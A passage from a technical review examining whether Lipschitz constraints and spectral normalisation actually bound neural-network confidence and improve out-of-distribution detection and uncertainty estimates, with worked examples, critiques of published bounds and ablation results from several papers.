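The three scores have the same L and are identical between the training inputs. Beyond them, confidence rises towards 1 with the first score, stays level with the second and drops to the minimum with the third. Only the third gives the low confidence wanted on OOD inputs, because of its shape rather than its L.

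A known Lipschitz constant can still provide an uncertainty estimate that grows with distance from the training data, if the network reports that estimate separately from its prediction. Suppose a network that predicts a number has L = 1, and the true function has a constant of 2. If the network is exactly right at a training input, its error at a distance of 0.5 from that input is at most (1 + 2) × 0.5 = 1.5. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) develops bounds of this kind for networks that combine spectrally normalised layers with splines, which are curves made of joined polynomials. The guarantee assumes a known constant for the true function, which is reasonable for some physical quantities, but class labels have no such constant. The error bound also leaves a classifier's softmax probabilities unchanged.

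### What lowering the constant does

Reducing L enough will limit confidence on distant inputs, but it also limits confidence on familiar ones. Suppose two training images of different classes are a distance D apart and the network classifies both correctly. The difference between the logits of those two classes has to change sign between the images, so the two margins sum to at most √2·L·D, and at least one of them is no larger than L·D/√2.

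*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 2.83 apart. With L = 1, the network's confidence on at least one of the two images cannot exceed 0.88, and with L = 0.1 it cannot exceed 0.55. Reaching 0.99 on both requires an L of at least 2.3.

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) observes that a classifier with no training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant wherever training points of different classes are very close together. A bound on the logits' Lipschitz constant limits confidence near these points but not accuracy, because scaling all the logits down by the same factor doesn't change any prediction.

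The class separation in the data allows much smaller Lipschitz constants than those that work best in practice. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are separated, some function with a constant set by that separation is both accurate and robust. They attribute the loss of accuracy in robust networks to current training methods. Huster and colleagues found a similar gap when they penalised the product of the layers' constants in a small digit classifier. Stronger penalties hurt performance on unperturbed digits, and the robustness certificates remained far weaker than the distances between classes would allow. They attribute part of the gap to the product bound, because limiting the product restricts the functions a network can represent more than limiting the true constant would.

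Lowering L without otherwise changing the classifier's function is equivalent to raising the softmax temperature. Dividing the bear classifier's score by ten reduces L from 0.25 to 0.025. Its confidence falls from 0.999 to 0.67 on the white image and from 0.80 to 0.53 on the polar bears. With two classes, such a division never changes which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

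With more classes, the order can change. Suppose one input has a margin of 1 over its closest rival and 20 over the other eight, while a second input has a margin of 3.5 over all nine rivals. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79. Dividing the logits by 4 changes these to 0.55 and 0.21, which reverses the order. The reversal helps detection if the first input is the familiar one and hurts it if the first input is OOD.

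Constraining L during training differs from rescaling afterwards, as the LiST experiments showed, because the network can learn a different function. That function might separate familiar and OOD inputs better, but the inequality does not guarantee this.

### Pixel distance and meaning

All these limits use the distance between pixel values. A small L can make confidence low on unfamiliar inputs and leave it high on familiar ones only if the unfamiliar inputs are farther from the training images than new inputs of the familiar kind are. Measurements within standard datasets give little reason to expect this for photographs.

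Park and colleagues measured Euclidean distances between training images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the label of the closest training image.

| Dataset | Closest pair from different classes | Farthest pair within a class | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.40 | 16.2 | 96.9% |
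| CIFAR-10 | 2.83 | 51.7 | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 52.5 | 17.6% |

Pixel distance is a good guide to the class for centred digits on a plain background, but a poor one for CIFAR-10. Nearly two-thirds of CIFAR-10 test images are closest to a training image of the wrong class, and two photographs of the same kind of object can be almost as far apart as a black image and a white one. The zero for CIFAR-100 means that the dataset contains identical images with different labels.

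The closest pairs are unusual. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Yang and colleagues measured distance as the largest change to any single pixel value and also found clear gaps between classes. The smallest gap was 0.21 in CIFAR-10 and 0.09 in SVHN, after they removed three duplicate or noisy images. Robustness tests on both datasets usually allow changes of up to 0.03, so these gaps leave room for networks that resist small perturbations. But every comparison is within a single dataset, so the gaps don't show that an unfamiliar object is farther away than a familiar one.

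In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which moved the image by a distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A Lipschitz bound allows the same maximum change in output in both cases, although a useful classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise.

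A better distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification itself. Under a perfect distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance would make no mistakes, so constructing the distance would already solve the classification task.

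### Changes in meaning that a network ignores

A network can also respond too little to a change that matters. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this excessive invariance. An upper Lipschitz bound cannot prevent it, just as it cannot prevent feature collapse.

They demonstrated it with an invertible network, one that can reconstruct an image exactly from its final features. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these features serve as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. The experiment had three steps:

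1. Run two images through the network.
2. Combine the logits of the first image with the remaining features of the second.
3. Run the network backwards to turn the combination into an image.

The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first, and therefore the same class probabilities. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of an ordinary 18-layer residual network. Jacobsen and colleagues then found images with nearly matching logits for an ordinary 152-layer network by using a gradient search. They partly blame cross-entropy loss, which does not push a network to use every feature that distinguishes the classes once a few are enough.

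The experiment also shows that a network can avoid feature collapse and still give different images identical logits. An invertible network gives different images different features, so it has no collapse in the strict sense, but its output layer may use only some of those features. This supports the case for an output layer that measures distance across all of them.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) reports similar behaviour in several common types of network. Its algorithm repeatedly changes an image in directions perpendicular to the local gradient, where small steps barely affect confidence. It reached images that people would consider completely different from the original, while confidence stayed nearly constant both throughout the changes and along the straight line between the two images.

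Reducing sensitivity can make excessive invariance worse. In a follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their classifier computes a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates. It is almost perfectly accurate on test points, and the distance it computes has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Moving a typical point on the inner sphere by about 0.7 through the ten ignored coordinates puts it on the outer sphere without changing the output.

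Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They edited 50 digits by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4, and asked people to label the results. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The researchers then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under changes of that size. Its labels matched the people's on only 12% of the edited digits. The proof was correct, but it assumed that an edited digit keeps its original label.

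On a small set of digits that people relabelled after changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, an ordinary network's predictions matched the new labels 33% of the time, while those of a network trained to resist changes of that size never matched. The second network was trained on perturbed images, without a Lipschitz constraint, and the edited images all still showed digits. But the minimum confidence guaranteed by a Lipschitz bound has the same effect on OOD inputs, since it keeps the prediction the same as for the original image, whatever the new image shows.

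### Measuring distance between features

The usual reply is to measure distance between learned features instead of pixels. Park and colleagues' results support this for classes seen in training. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour classifier was 35.5% accurate using pixels and 92.8% accurate using the features of an ordinary 18-layer network, which was itself 92.9% accurate.

However, those features are learned from the known classes and may not distinguish an unknown class from a known one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and then tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. A detector that fits a Gaussian to each class's features, much as DDU does, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than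 guessing.

Li and colleagues argue that this is because detectors don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether its features are unusual, and confidence measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose. For example, a network is often uncertain about ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects, although they are familiar. The AUROC for separating these photographs from OOD images was only about 0.6.

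They also estimated how much of the problem a better detector could solve. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, an advantage ordinary detectors don't have. On a difficult ImageNet comparison, its AUROC was still below 0.95, even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Gaussian detector's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

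DDU's success with house numbers shows that unusual features can be a very good sign that an image is unfamiliar when it differs enough from the training data. Li and colleagues' conclusion that it is fundamentally flawed to detect OOD inputs using classifiers trained only on familiar data therefore seems too strong in practice. Their objection is much stronger for near-OOD inputs, such as dogs shown to a network trained only on cats.

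The dog experiment used an ordinary network, without the lower bound in bi-Lipschitz features that is meant to prevent such overlap. However, the minimum distance this bound guarantees between the features of a dog and those of a training cat is only proportional to the distance between their pixels. A photograph of a dog may be closer in pixels to a training cat than a new photograph of a cat is, so a network can satisfy the bound and still place the dog's features closer to the training cat's than the new cat's features are.

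## Whether trained networks satisfy the bounds claimed for them

The limits in the previous section require knowing a network's Lipschitz constant L, which is unknown for most trained networks. Researchers can estimate L from samples, which tends to underestimate it, or multiply the layers' constants, which can overestimate it by many orders of magnitude. Methods meant to impose a bound also vary in whether the trained network satisfies it.

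### Estimates from below and bounds from above

Computing L exactly for a ReLU network means checking every region in which the network is linear. Each hidden unit is either on or off, so a network with 100 hidden units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, although many never occur. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) cites a proof that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so every known method can require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

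Researchers compute a lower and an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, L. The lower bound is the network's steepest slope at any training input, since L cannot be smaller than a slope the network actually has. The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

In a small test, Khromov and Singh trained a network on three overlapping classes in a square ten units wide. The Lipschitz estimate from the training data was 135.8, and the product of the layers' bounds was 389.1. Sampling a million points across the square gave 144.2, much closer to the estimate than to the product. They explain that the network is steepest at the boundaries between classes, which run close to the training points. But even a perfect estimate would do little to limit confidence here, because with L = 144 and three classes, the ceiling on confidence reaches 0.99 at a distance of only 0.03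 from a point with equal logits.

The gap widens with depth. For a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the estimate from data. It was already around 10²⁷ before training. For an image transformer, Khromov and Singh could report only the estimate from data, because dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Khromov and Singh also looked for steeper slopes than they had found at the training images. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images where an 18-layer network had the steepest slopes and blended them into a million mixtures. The slopes at the mixtures were higher, but by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence that the lower estimate is realistic on and between familiar photographs. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs, which need not lie between familiar ones, and no amount of sampling can rule out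 a steeper point elsewhere. They also calculate that sampling all of ImageNet once would take almost as much computation as training the network.

Their measurements do support the claim that training makes networks steeper. On a small set of one-dimensional digit signals, the lower estimate grew 63-fold during training for a network with 256 units per hidden layer and 40-fold for one with 65,536. Growth was similar with a squared-error loss, so cross-entropy's incentive for ever larger logits cannot fully explain it.

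### Where spectral normalisation falls short

Spectral normalisation is supposed to keep the product of the layers' constants small by dividing each layer's weights by an estimate of their largest singular value. The estimate comes from the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so a layer's constant can end up above its target. For example, a matrix that triples one coordinate and doubles another has a largest singular value of 3. If the power method starts from a vector with two equal coordinates, its first three estimates are 2.55, 2.86 and 2.97. Dividing the weights by 2.86 instead of 3 leaves the layer with a constant of 1.05. An excess of 5% in each of 28 layers raises the product bound from 1 to 3.9. In practice the error is often smaller, because implementations usually keep the vector from one training step to the next and the weights change only slightly in between.

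Convolutional layers introduce a larger error. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. A common shortcut is to flatten the kernel into a matrix and normalise that, although the layer never multiplies its whole input by this matrix.

A 3×3 kernel whose nine weights are all 1/9 replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. Flattened into a single row, the kernel has a singular value of 1/3. But the convolution leaves a uniform grey image unchanged if the image wraps round at its edges, so the convolution's Lipschitz constant is 1. Dividing the weights by the singular value of 1/3 therefore produces a convolution with a constant of 3. Two dozen layers with the same error would have a product bound of about 3 × 10¹¹. Some implementations avoid this error by applying the power method to the convolution itself.

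Batch normalisation can cancel the limit that spectral normalisation places on a layer. It divides each channel of features by that channel's standard deviation and multiplies the result by a learned gain. If spectral normalisation makes a layer's outputs ten times smaller, their standard deviation is also ten times smaller, so the division undoes the reduction. This can occur in SNGP because it does not constrain the batch normalisation layers.

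### Twelve residual blocks

The two-sided guarantee for residual networks requires each block's correction to have a Lipschitz constant α below 1. Spectral normalisation in image networks commonly uses coefficients of 3 and 6. In the 28-layer network used to test SNGP and DDU, each correction contains two convolutions, so a coefficient of 3 allows α to reach 9 and a coefficient of 6 allows it to reach 36, even if batch normalisation doesn't increase it.

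When α is 1 or more, there is no lower bound, and the upper bound is too loose to be useful. Even with the smaller coefficient, distances could grow by a factor of (1 + 9)¹², or a trillion, across the network's twelve blocks. The proof also assumes that each block adds its unchanged input to the correction, but three of the blocks cannot do this because they change the number of features.

A coefficient sets only an upper limit, and a trained layer may stay well below it. But the proof does not apply unless someone checks that the layer stays within that limit. Even where the proof applies, the bounds are wide. The table lists them for twelve blocks.

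| α | Distances may shrink by a factor of | Distances may grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.056 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 4,096 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10¹² | 2,213 |

A black CIFAR image and a white one are about 55 apart. With α = 0.9, the guarantee allows their features to be as close as 6 × 10⁻¹¹, too small a difference for 32-bit arithmetic to represent between numbers close to 1. Keeping the shrinkage to a factor of 2 would require an α of about 0.056, which would severely limit how much each block can change its input. These figures are for the worst case, in which every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. A real network may shrink it much less, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

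Smith, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can Convolutional ResNets Approximately Preserve Input Distances?* that the theoretical link between spectral normalisation and the two-sided bound holds only under conditions that are not met in practice. Some of them had themselves helped to develop DUQ and DUE.

They offer a narrower explanation for why the methods nevertheless work. Under mild assumptions, they prove a lower bound on distances between the low-frequency parts of images, roughly what remains after heavy blurring. Images with different broad patterns of light and colour should therefore keep different features, but the bound doesn't guarantee this for images that differ only in fine detail. If this explanation is right, the constraint should help most with OOD images that look different at a glance, and less with a new object that differs from a familiar one in its details.

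### LRFormer's published bound

LRFormer has a published formula for the Lipschitz constant of each layer, so anyone can put numbers into it. Ye and colleagues multiply the constants of two LayerNorm steps by terms for the attention weights and the linear maps that follow. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the entries of a feature vector, divides them by their standard deviation and applies learned gains. It adds a small number ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. For a vector with N entries, their constant is

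N · (largest gain) / √ε

The paper doesn't give N or ε. With N = 384 entries, gains of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, which are ordinary values for a small image transformer, the constant is 384,000. Two such steps give about 1.5 × 10¹¹ per layer, or about 10⁶⁷ over six layers, excluding attention.

Part of this comes from mixing two kinds of distance. Ye and colleagues derive the LayerNorm constant by measuring the largest change in any single entry, but they use Euclidean constants for the linear maps. Multiplying constants is valid only if they all use the same distance. In Euclidean distance the factor N is unnecessary, and LayerNorm's constant is 1,000. Six layers then give 10³⁶, which is still far too large to limit the network's confidence. A Lipschitz bound has to cover every vector, including those whose entries are almost equal, which are the only ones where LayerNorm is this steep. When the entries'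 standard deviation is near 1, its slope is about 1.

The attention term covers only the attention weights, but the layer's output is those weights multiplied by value vectors computed from the input. If a weight changes by 0.01, the output moves by 1 when the value vector has length 100, and by 100 when it has length 10,000. The term is also not a constant, because it is inversely proportional to the size of the input vectors. LayerNorm limits this second problem after the first layer by giving most vectors a standard length.

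The last step of the derivation is also wrong. It replaces the size of the queries with the size of the input times the size of the query matrix. That product is never smaller than the size of the queries, so dividing by it gives a smaller number, which is no longer an upper bound. This matters whenever the query matrix has fewer outputs than inputs, because such a matrix turns some non-zero inputs into queries of zero. Near those inputs, LRFormer divides its scores by a number close to zero, and a tiny change in the input can shift nearly all the attention from one patch to another.

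The supplement contains no proof of a lower bound for attention. LayerNorm cannot have a lower bound because it subtracts the mean, so different inputs such as (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) produce the same output.

LRFormer may still rank OOD inputs better than other transformers, but the published bound cannot explain why. LRFormer divides the attention scores by the size of the queries and inputs, which stops attention from sharpening as the features grow. This could improve the ranking without giving the network a useful Lipschitz constant.

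### How often a penalty is violated

Adding a penalty to the training loss does not guarantee that a network will meet its target Lipschitz bound, and one recent test shows how far from the target a trained network can be. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, trained small convolutional networks to compute features, then classified each image by its nearest prototype, an image that represents a class. They added random noise to each training image and penalised the network whenever the features of the original and noisy images differed by more than 0.032 times the distance between the images. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

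After training, they counted how many of these pairs broke the limit. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The accuracies are for the same networks with an ordinary linear output layer.

| Dataset | λ | Pairs over the limit | Mean stretch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
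| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

With λ = 10, the value Khan and colleagues used in their main experiments, nearly every pair on CIFAR-10 exceeded the limit, by a factor of about 2.5 on average. A stronger penalty reduced the violations but never eliminated them. On Imagenette, it also severely reduced accuracy, which had been 76.4% with λ = 1.

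These figures also understate the largest stretch, because random noise rarely points in the direction that is stretched most. The CIFAR-10 network turns 3,072 pixel values into 64 features. A linear map of that shape ignores all but 64 of the 3,072 independent directions, and most of a random change falls in the directions it ignores. Even if it stretched the other 64 equally, it would stretch random noise only about a seventh as much as a change along one of them. A mean stretch of 0.081 would then imply a constant of at least 0.56, more than 17 times the target. This estimate is rough, because a deep network isn't linear over steps of this size, but it shows that the largest stretch can be far above the mean.

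Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their sampled average is a lower bound on the true constant, and they describe the robustness they report as empirical rather than certified. On MNIST, the penalty still almost doubled the average size of the smallest change that an attack needed to alter the prototype classifier's prediction, from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, where the network violated the limit almost everywhere, the average was 0.194 with or without the penalty.

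### Networks that satisfy a bound by construction

A 1-Lipschitz network avoids most of these problems. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product of those constants is also at most 1, so no estimate is needed. But the LiST experiments showed how much accuracy a network can lose when its constant is held to 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt* that such models often underfit even CIFAR-100 and do markedly worse on ImageNet. Most have no more than 32 million parameters, and enlarging them soon stops helping.

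LipNeXt has one to two billion parameters and orthogonal weight matrices. These matrices preserve distances, so the product bound of 1 is close to the network's real behaviour. Earlier designs recomputed each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step, which is slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation. The exact formula for this rotation is an infinite series, but training steps are so small that the first few terms are nearly enough.

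Cutting the series short leaves a slight error. With the shortest version, which stops at the squared term, a single update can stretch a vector by at most about 2 parts in 10 million. A thousand such updates could stretch it by about 0.02%. Hu and colleagues remove the accumulated error at the end of each pass through the data by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

Convolutions are harder to make distance-preserving. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with images that wrap round at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. The averaging kernel described above does not preserve distances because it blurs away fine detail. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions. Instead, it moves some of the features to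 neighbouring positions, and the orthogonal matrices mix them.

Hu and colleagues measure certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and whose classification provably stays the same under any change within a given distance. On ImageNet, at a distance of 1, LipNeXt improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8%, and its performance kept improving with size. This is evidence against the view that 1-Lipschitz networks cannot scale. But the comparison is with other Lipschitz networks, so it does not show that they have caught up with ordinary ones.

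LipNeXt's Lipschitz bound does not rule out feature collapse. The network's orthogonal layers preserve distances, but its nonlinearity is based on the absolute value, which gives 3 and −3 the same output. The network can therefore still map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one.

Even when the proof behind a certification method is correct, a program that implements it can be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found that earlier programs for certifying Lipschitz-bounded networks were unsound in some circumstances, and that an attacker could exploit this. One cause is the power method, which can underestimate L. If L is underestimated by 5%, the certified distance is about 5% too large, and an input inside that distance may change the prediction. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny,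 a programming language that checks a program against a mathematical specification, and proved that it certifies an output only when the network is robust there.

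## What experiments show when the constraint is switched on and off

A constraint can change what a network learns even if the trained network doesn't satisfy the intended bound. For example, spectral normalisation usually uses coefficients too large for the two-sided guarantee, but a normalised network might still separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones better than an ordinary network does. Testing this requires training networks with and without the constraint and comparing them.

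### What a fair comparison holds fixed

SNGP adds spectral normalisation and also replaces the output layer, so its advantage over an ordinary network could come from either change or both. A fair test changes only the constraint and keeps the backbone, training data, output layer and uncertainty score the same. It also trains each network several times, because results vary from run to run.

Tuning complicates comparisons between networks trained with and without a Lipschitz constraint, because the best learning rate or depth may differ between them. Keeping the ordinary network's settings can put the constrained network at a disadvantage, but choosing new ones means that the constraint is no longer the only difference.

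A finding of no effect means little unless the experimenters checked that the constraint was active. If a layer's largest singular value is 4 and the coefficient is 6, spectral normalisation leaves the weights unchanged, so the layer is the same as an unconstrained one.

### Four versions of one network

In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues trained two partial versions of SNGP, one with spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer, and one with the Gaussian process output layer but no spectral normalisation. With the ordinary network and full SNGP, these cover all four combinations of the two components. The table gives AUPR for OOD detection, averaged over ten runs. The image tests use the 28-layer residual network, and the test on requests to a chatbot uses BERT.

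| Training data, OOD data | Ordinary | Normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.781 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.835 | 0.859 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Supported requests, unsupported requests | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.831 | 0.880 |

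With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, spectral normalisation alone raised AUPR from the ordinary network's 0.781 to 0.974. This gain is probably due more to an unusually weak baseline than to spectral normalisation. The seven methods other than the ordinary network all scored at least 0.960 in the same comparison. One of them, the ordinary architecture with dropout, averaged over ten predictions, scored 0.971 without any Lipschitz constraint. In the 2022 version of the work, the ordinary network's AUROC on this pair was only 0.014 below SNGP's.

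The rest of that column is much less impressive. Normalisation alone gained 0.024 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, made practically no difference to the networks trained on CIFAR-100, and lowered AUPR on the chatbot requests by 0.024. (AUROC on those requests rose, from 0.897 to 0.922, so even the direction of the effect depends on the metric.)

Adding normalisation to a network that already had the Gaussian process layer helped in all five tests, by 0.014 to 0.055. In the CIFAR-100 tests, which are the most informative, neither normalisation nor the Gaussian process layer helped by itself, but together they raised AUPR by 0.041 on SVHN and 0.056 on CIFAR-10. People who want distances preserved in both directions would expect this pattern, since preserving distances better is of little use if the output layer doesn't use them.

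The choice of score may have favoured SNGP. Liu and colleagues ranked inputs by the Dempster-Shafer metric because it worked better for distance-aware models. Adding the same number to every logit changes this metric but leaves confidence unchanged, so these results don't show that any version was less confident on OOD inputs.

### Calibration got worse without the Gaussian process

The same experiments also measured ECE. The last column shows a competing method that also uses a Gaussian process layer but regularises the network with dropout and averages ten predictions.

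| Test data | Ordinary | Normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) | Gaussian process and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.153 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.085 | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.085 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.166 | 0.117 | 0.159 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

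Spectral normalisation alone increased ECE on every test set, although the increase on clean CIFAR-10 images is within the reported spread. Adding it to the Gaussian process layer reduced ECE on every test set.

For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average confidence can be roughly estimated from accuracy and ECE. It equals their sum if the network is overconfident in every bin, which is likely on corrupted images, and is lower otherwise. On that assumption, average confidence was about 88% for the ordinary network, 90% with normalisation alone, 89% with the Gaussian process alone and 84% with both. The first two networks had almost the same accuracy, 72.9% and 72.5%, so normalisation alone seems to have made the network slightly more confident on corrupted images, although an upper bound on sensitivity is supposed to make it less confident.

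A likely reason is that SNGP normalises only the hidden layers, while an ordinary output layer on top of them can have weights of any size. If normalisation made the features ten times smaller, output weights ten times larger would produce exactly the same logits. The version with normalisation alone therefore has no useful limit on the Lipschitz constant of its logits. Its poor calibration suggests that normalising the hidden layers is not enough to produce calibrated predictions, but it is not evidence against the ceiling on confidence.

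The chatbot result comes closest to measuring confidence on OOD inputs, because Liu and colleagues say they measured calibration on supported and unsupported requests together. Normalisation alone raised ECE from 0.024 to 0.037, while full SNGP lowered it to 0.014. Negative log-likelihood barely changed from ordinary BERT's 3.56 with either component alone (3.57 and 3.59), but fell to 1.22 with both. These figures average over both kinds of request, so they don't isolate confidence on the unsupported ones.

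Liu and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on two toy datasets, one made of two flat ovals of points and the other of two interlocking crescents, then coloured the plane by uncertainty. With the Gaussian process layer alone, uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the class boundary. They think this is because the unconstrained layers had discarded information not needed for classification. When they added normalisation, the map resembled that of an exact Gaussian process. They did not draw a map for normalisation alone.

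### A benchmark with known uncertainty

OOD detection tests uncertainty only indirectly. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the correct uncertainty is known. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, such as chemical measurements of wine, but replaced the outcomes with the values of a function drawn at random from a known distribution, plus noise. Because they knew the distribution, they could calculate how probable each function was given a network's training sample.

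From this they computed the network's posterior risk at each input, which is its expected loss averaged over the functions that remain plausible. With squared error, the part that more knowledge could remove is

excess risk = variance of the plausible values + (prediction − their mean)²

Suppose the true value at some input is equally likely to be 4 or 6, and the network predicts 7. The mean is 5 and the variance is 1, so the excess risk is 1 + 4 = 5. A method that measures only the spread of plausible values would give 1 and leave out the 4 that comes from the network's own error.

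Wizgall and colleagues then measured how well each method's uncertainty estimates ranked the inputs, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. A version of SNGP for numerical predictions scored 0.65, one of the two best results among 17 methods. Deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on an unconstrained network, scored 0.38. The two methods differ in their output layers as well as in the constraint, so Wizgall and colleagues tested the constraint separately.

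They trained each of eight other methods in three ways: normally, with spectral normalisation, and with weight decay, a standard regulariser that pulls all the weights towards zero. They made the weight decay 100 to 1,000 times stronger than usual to test whether any strong regulariser would have the same effect. They tested each method on 195 artificial problems. The table shows changes relative to normal training.

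| Method | Correlation, normalisation | Correlation, weight decay | Prediction error with normalisation, as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.103 | +0.049 | 0.48 |
| Function-space Laplace | +0.108 | +0.046 | 0.38 |
| DEUP | +0.108 | +0.020 | 0.44 |
| Evidential network | +0.109 | +0.023 | 0.48 |
| SWAG | −0.080 | −0.016 | 0.62 |
| Dropout | −0.006 | −0.020 | 0.83 |
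| Ensemble | +0.002 | −0.001 | 0.78 |
| Ensemble on subsamples | −0.026 | −0.035 | 0.75 |

The first four methods estimate uncertainty from the features of a single network. Last-layer Laplace treats the output weights as uncertain, as Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig do, and the function-space version makes its starting assumptions about the network's function instead of its weights. DEUP trains a second network to predict the errors of the first. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. Spectral normalisation improved all four by about 0.1, at least twice as much as weight decay did.

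The other four methods measure disagreement between several networks, or between altered copies of one network. SWAG, for example, samples weights from around the path that training took. Normalisation did little for the ensembles and dropout, and made SWAG worse. This makes sense if the constraint works by improving features, since disagreement between networks depends on more than any one network's features.

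The last column complicates the comparison. Wizgall and colleagues retuned every setting after adding the constraint, and the prediction error fell by more than half for the first four methods. Lower error can raise the correlation even if the uncertainty estimates don't improve. As the prediction approaches the mean of the plausible values, the squared term in the excess risk disappears, leaving only the variance, which all these methods track better than the squared term.

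But the constraint also improved the uncertainty estimates' correlation with the variance alone, by between 0.077 and 0.258. The variance depends on the data and not on the network's predictions, so this improvement must come from better uncertainty estimates and not from lower prediction error.

### Does preserving distances explain the gain?

Wizgall and colleagues also tested whether the constraint preserved distances. For each problem, they drew 20,000 pairs of inputs, kept the closest quarter, and calculated the correlation between the distance separating the inputs and the distance separating their features. Spectral normalisation raised this correlation for all eight methods, by 0.21 on average. Weight decay raised it by only 0.01.

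The constraint made the networks preserve distances better in practice, but the two-sided theorem for residual networks does not explain why. The coefficients ranged up to 3, which is too large for the theorem's guarantee to hold. The blocks also applied ReLU after adding the correction to the input, and ReLU can turn two different sums into zero.

To test whether this accounted for the better uncertainty estimates, Wizgall and colleagues fitted a regression to the changes from one form of training to another:

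change in correlation with the variance = a · (change in distance preservation) + b · (change in log error) + c · (1 for normalisation, 0 for weight decay) + d · (change in depth) + a constant for each dataset

If normalisation works by preserving distances, *a* should be positive and *c* close to zero, because knowing which regulariser a network used should add no information once its distance preservation is known. If it works by making the network more accurate, *b* should account for the gain instead.

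For last-layer Laplace, *a* was 0.40 and *c* was 0.00, in units of standard deviations. For function-space Laplace, they were 0.51 and −0.08. Neither value of *c* was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accuracy contributed less in both cases. Across all eight methods, the advantage of normalisation fell from 0.11 to 0.01 once the regression accounted for preservation, accuracy and depth.

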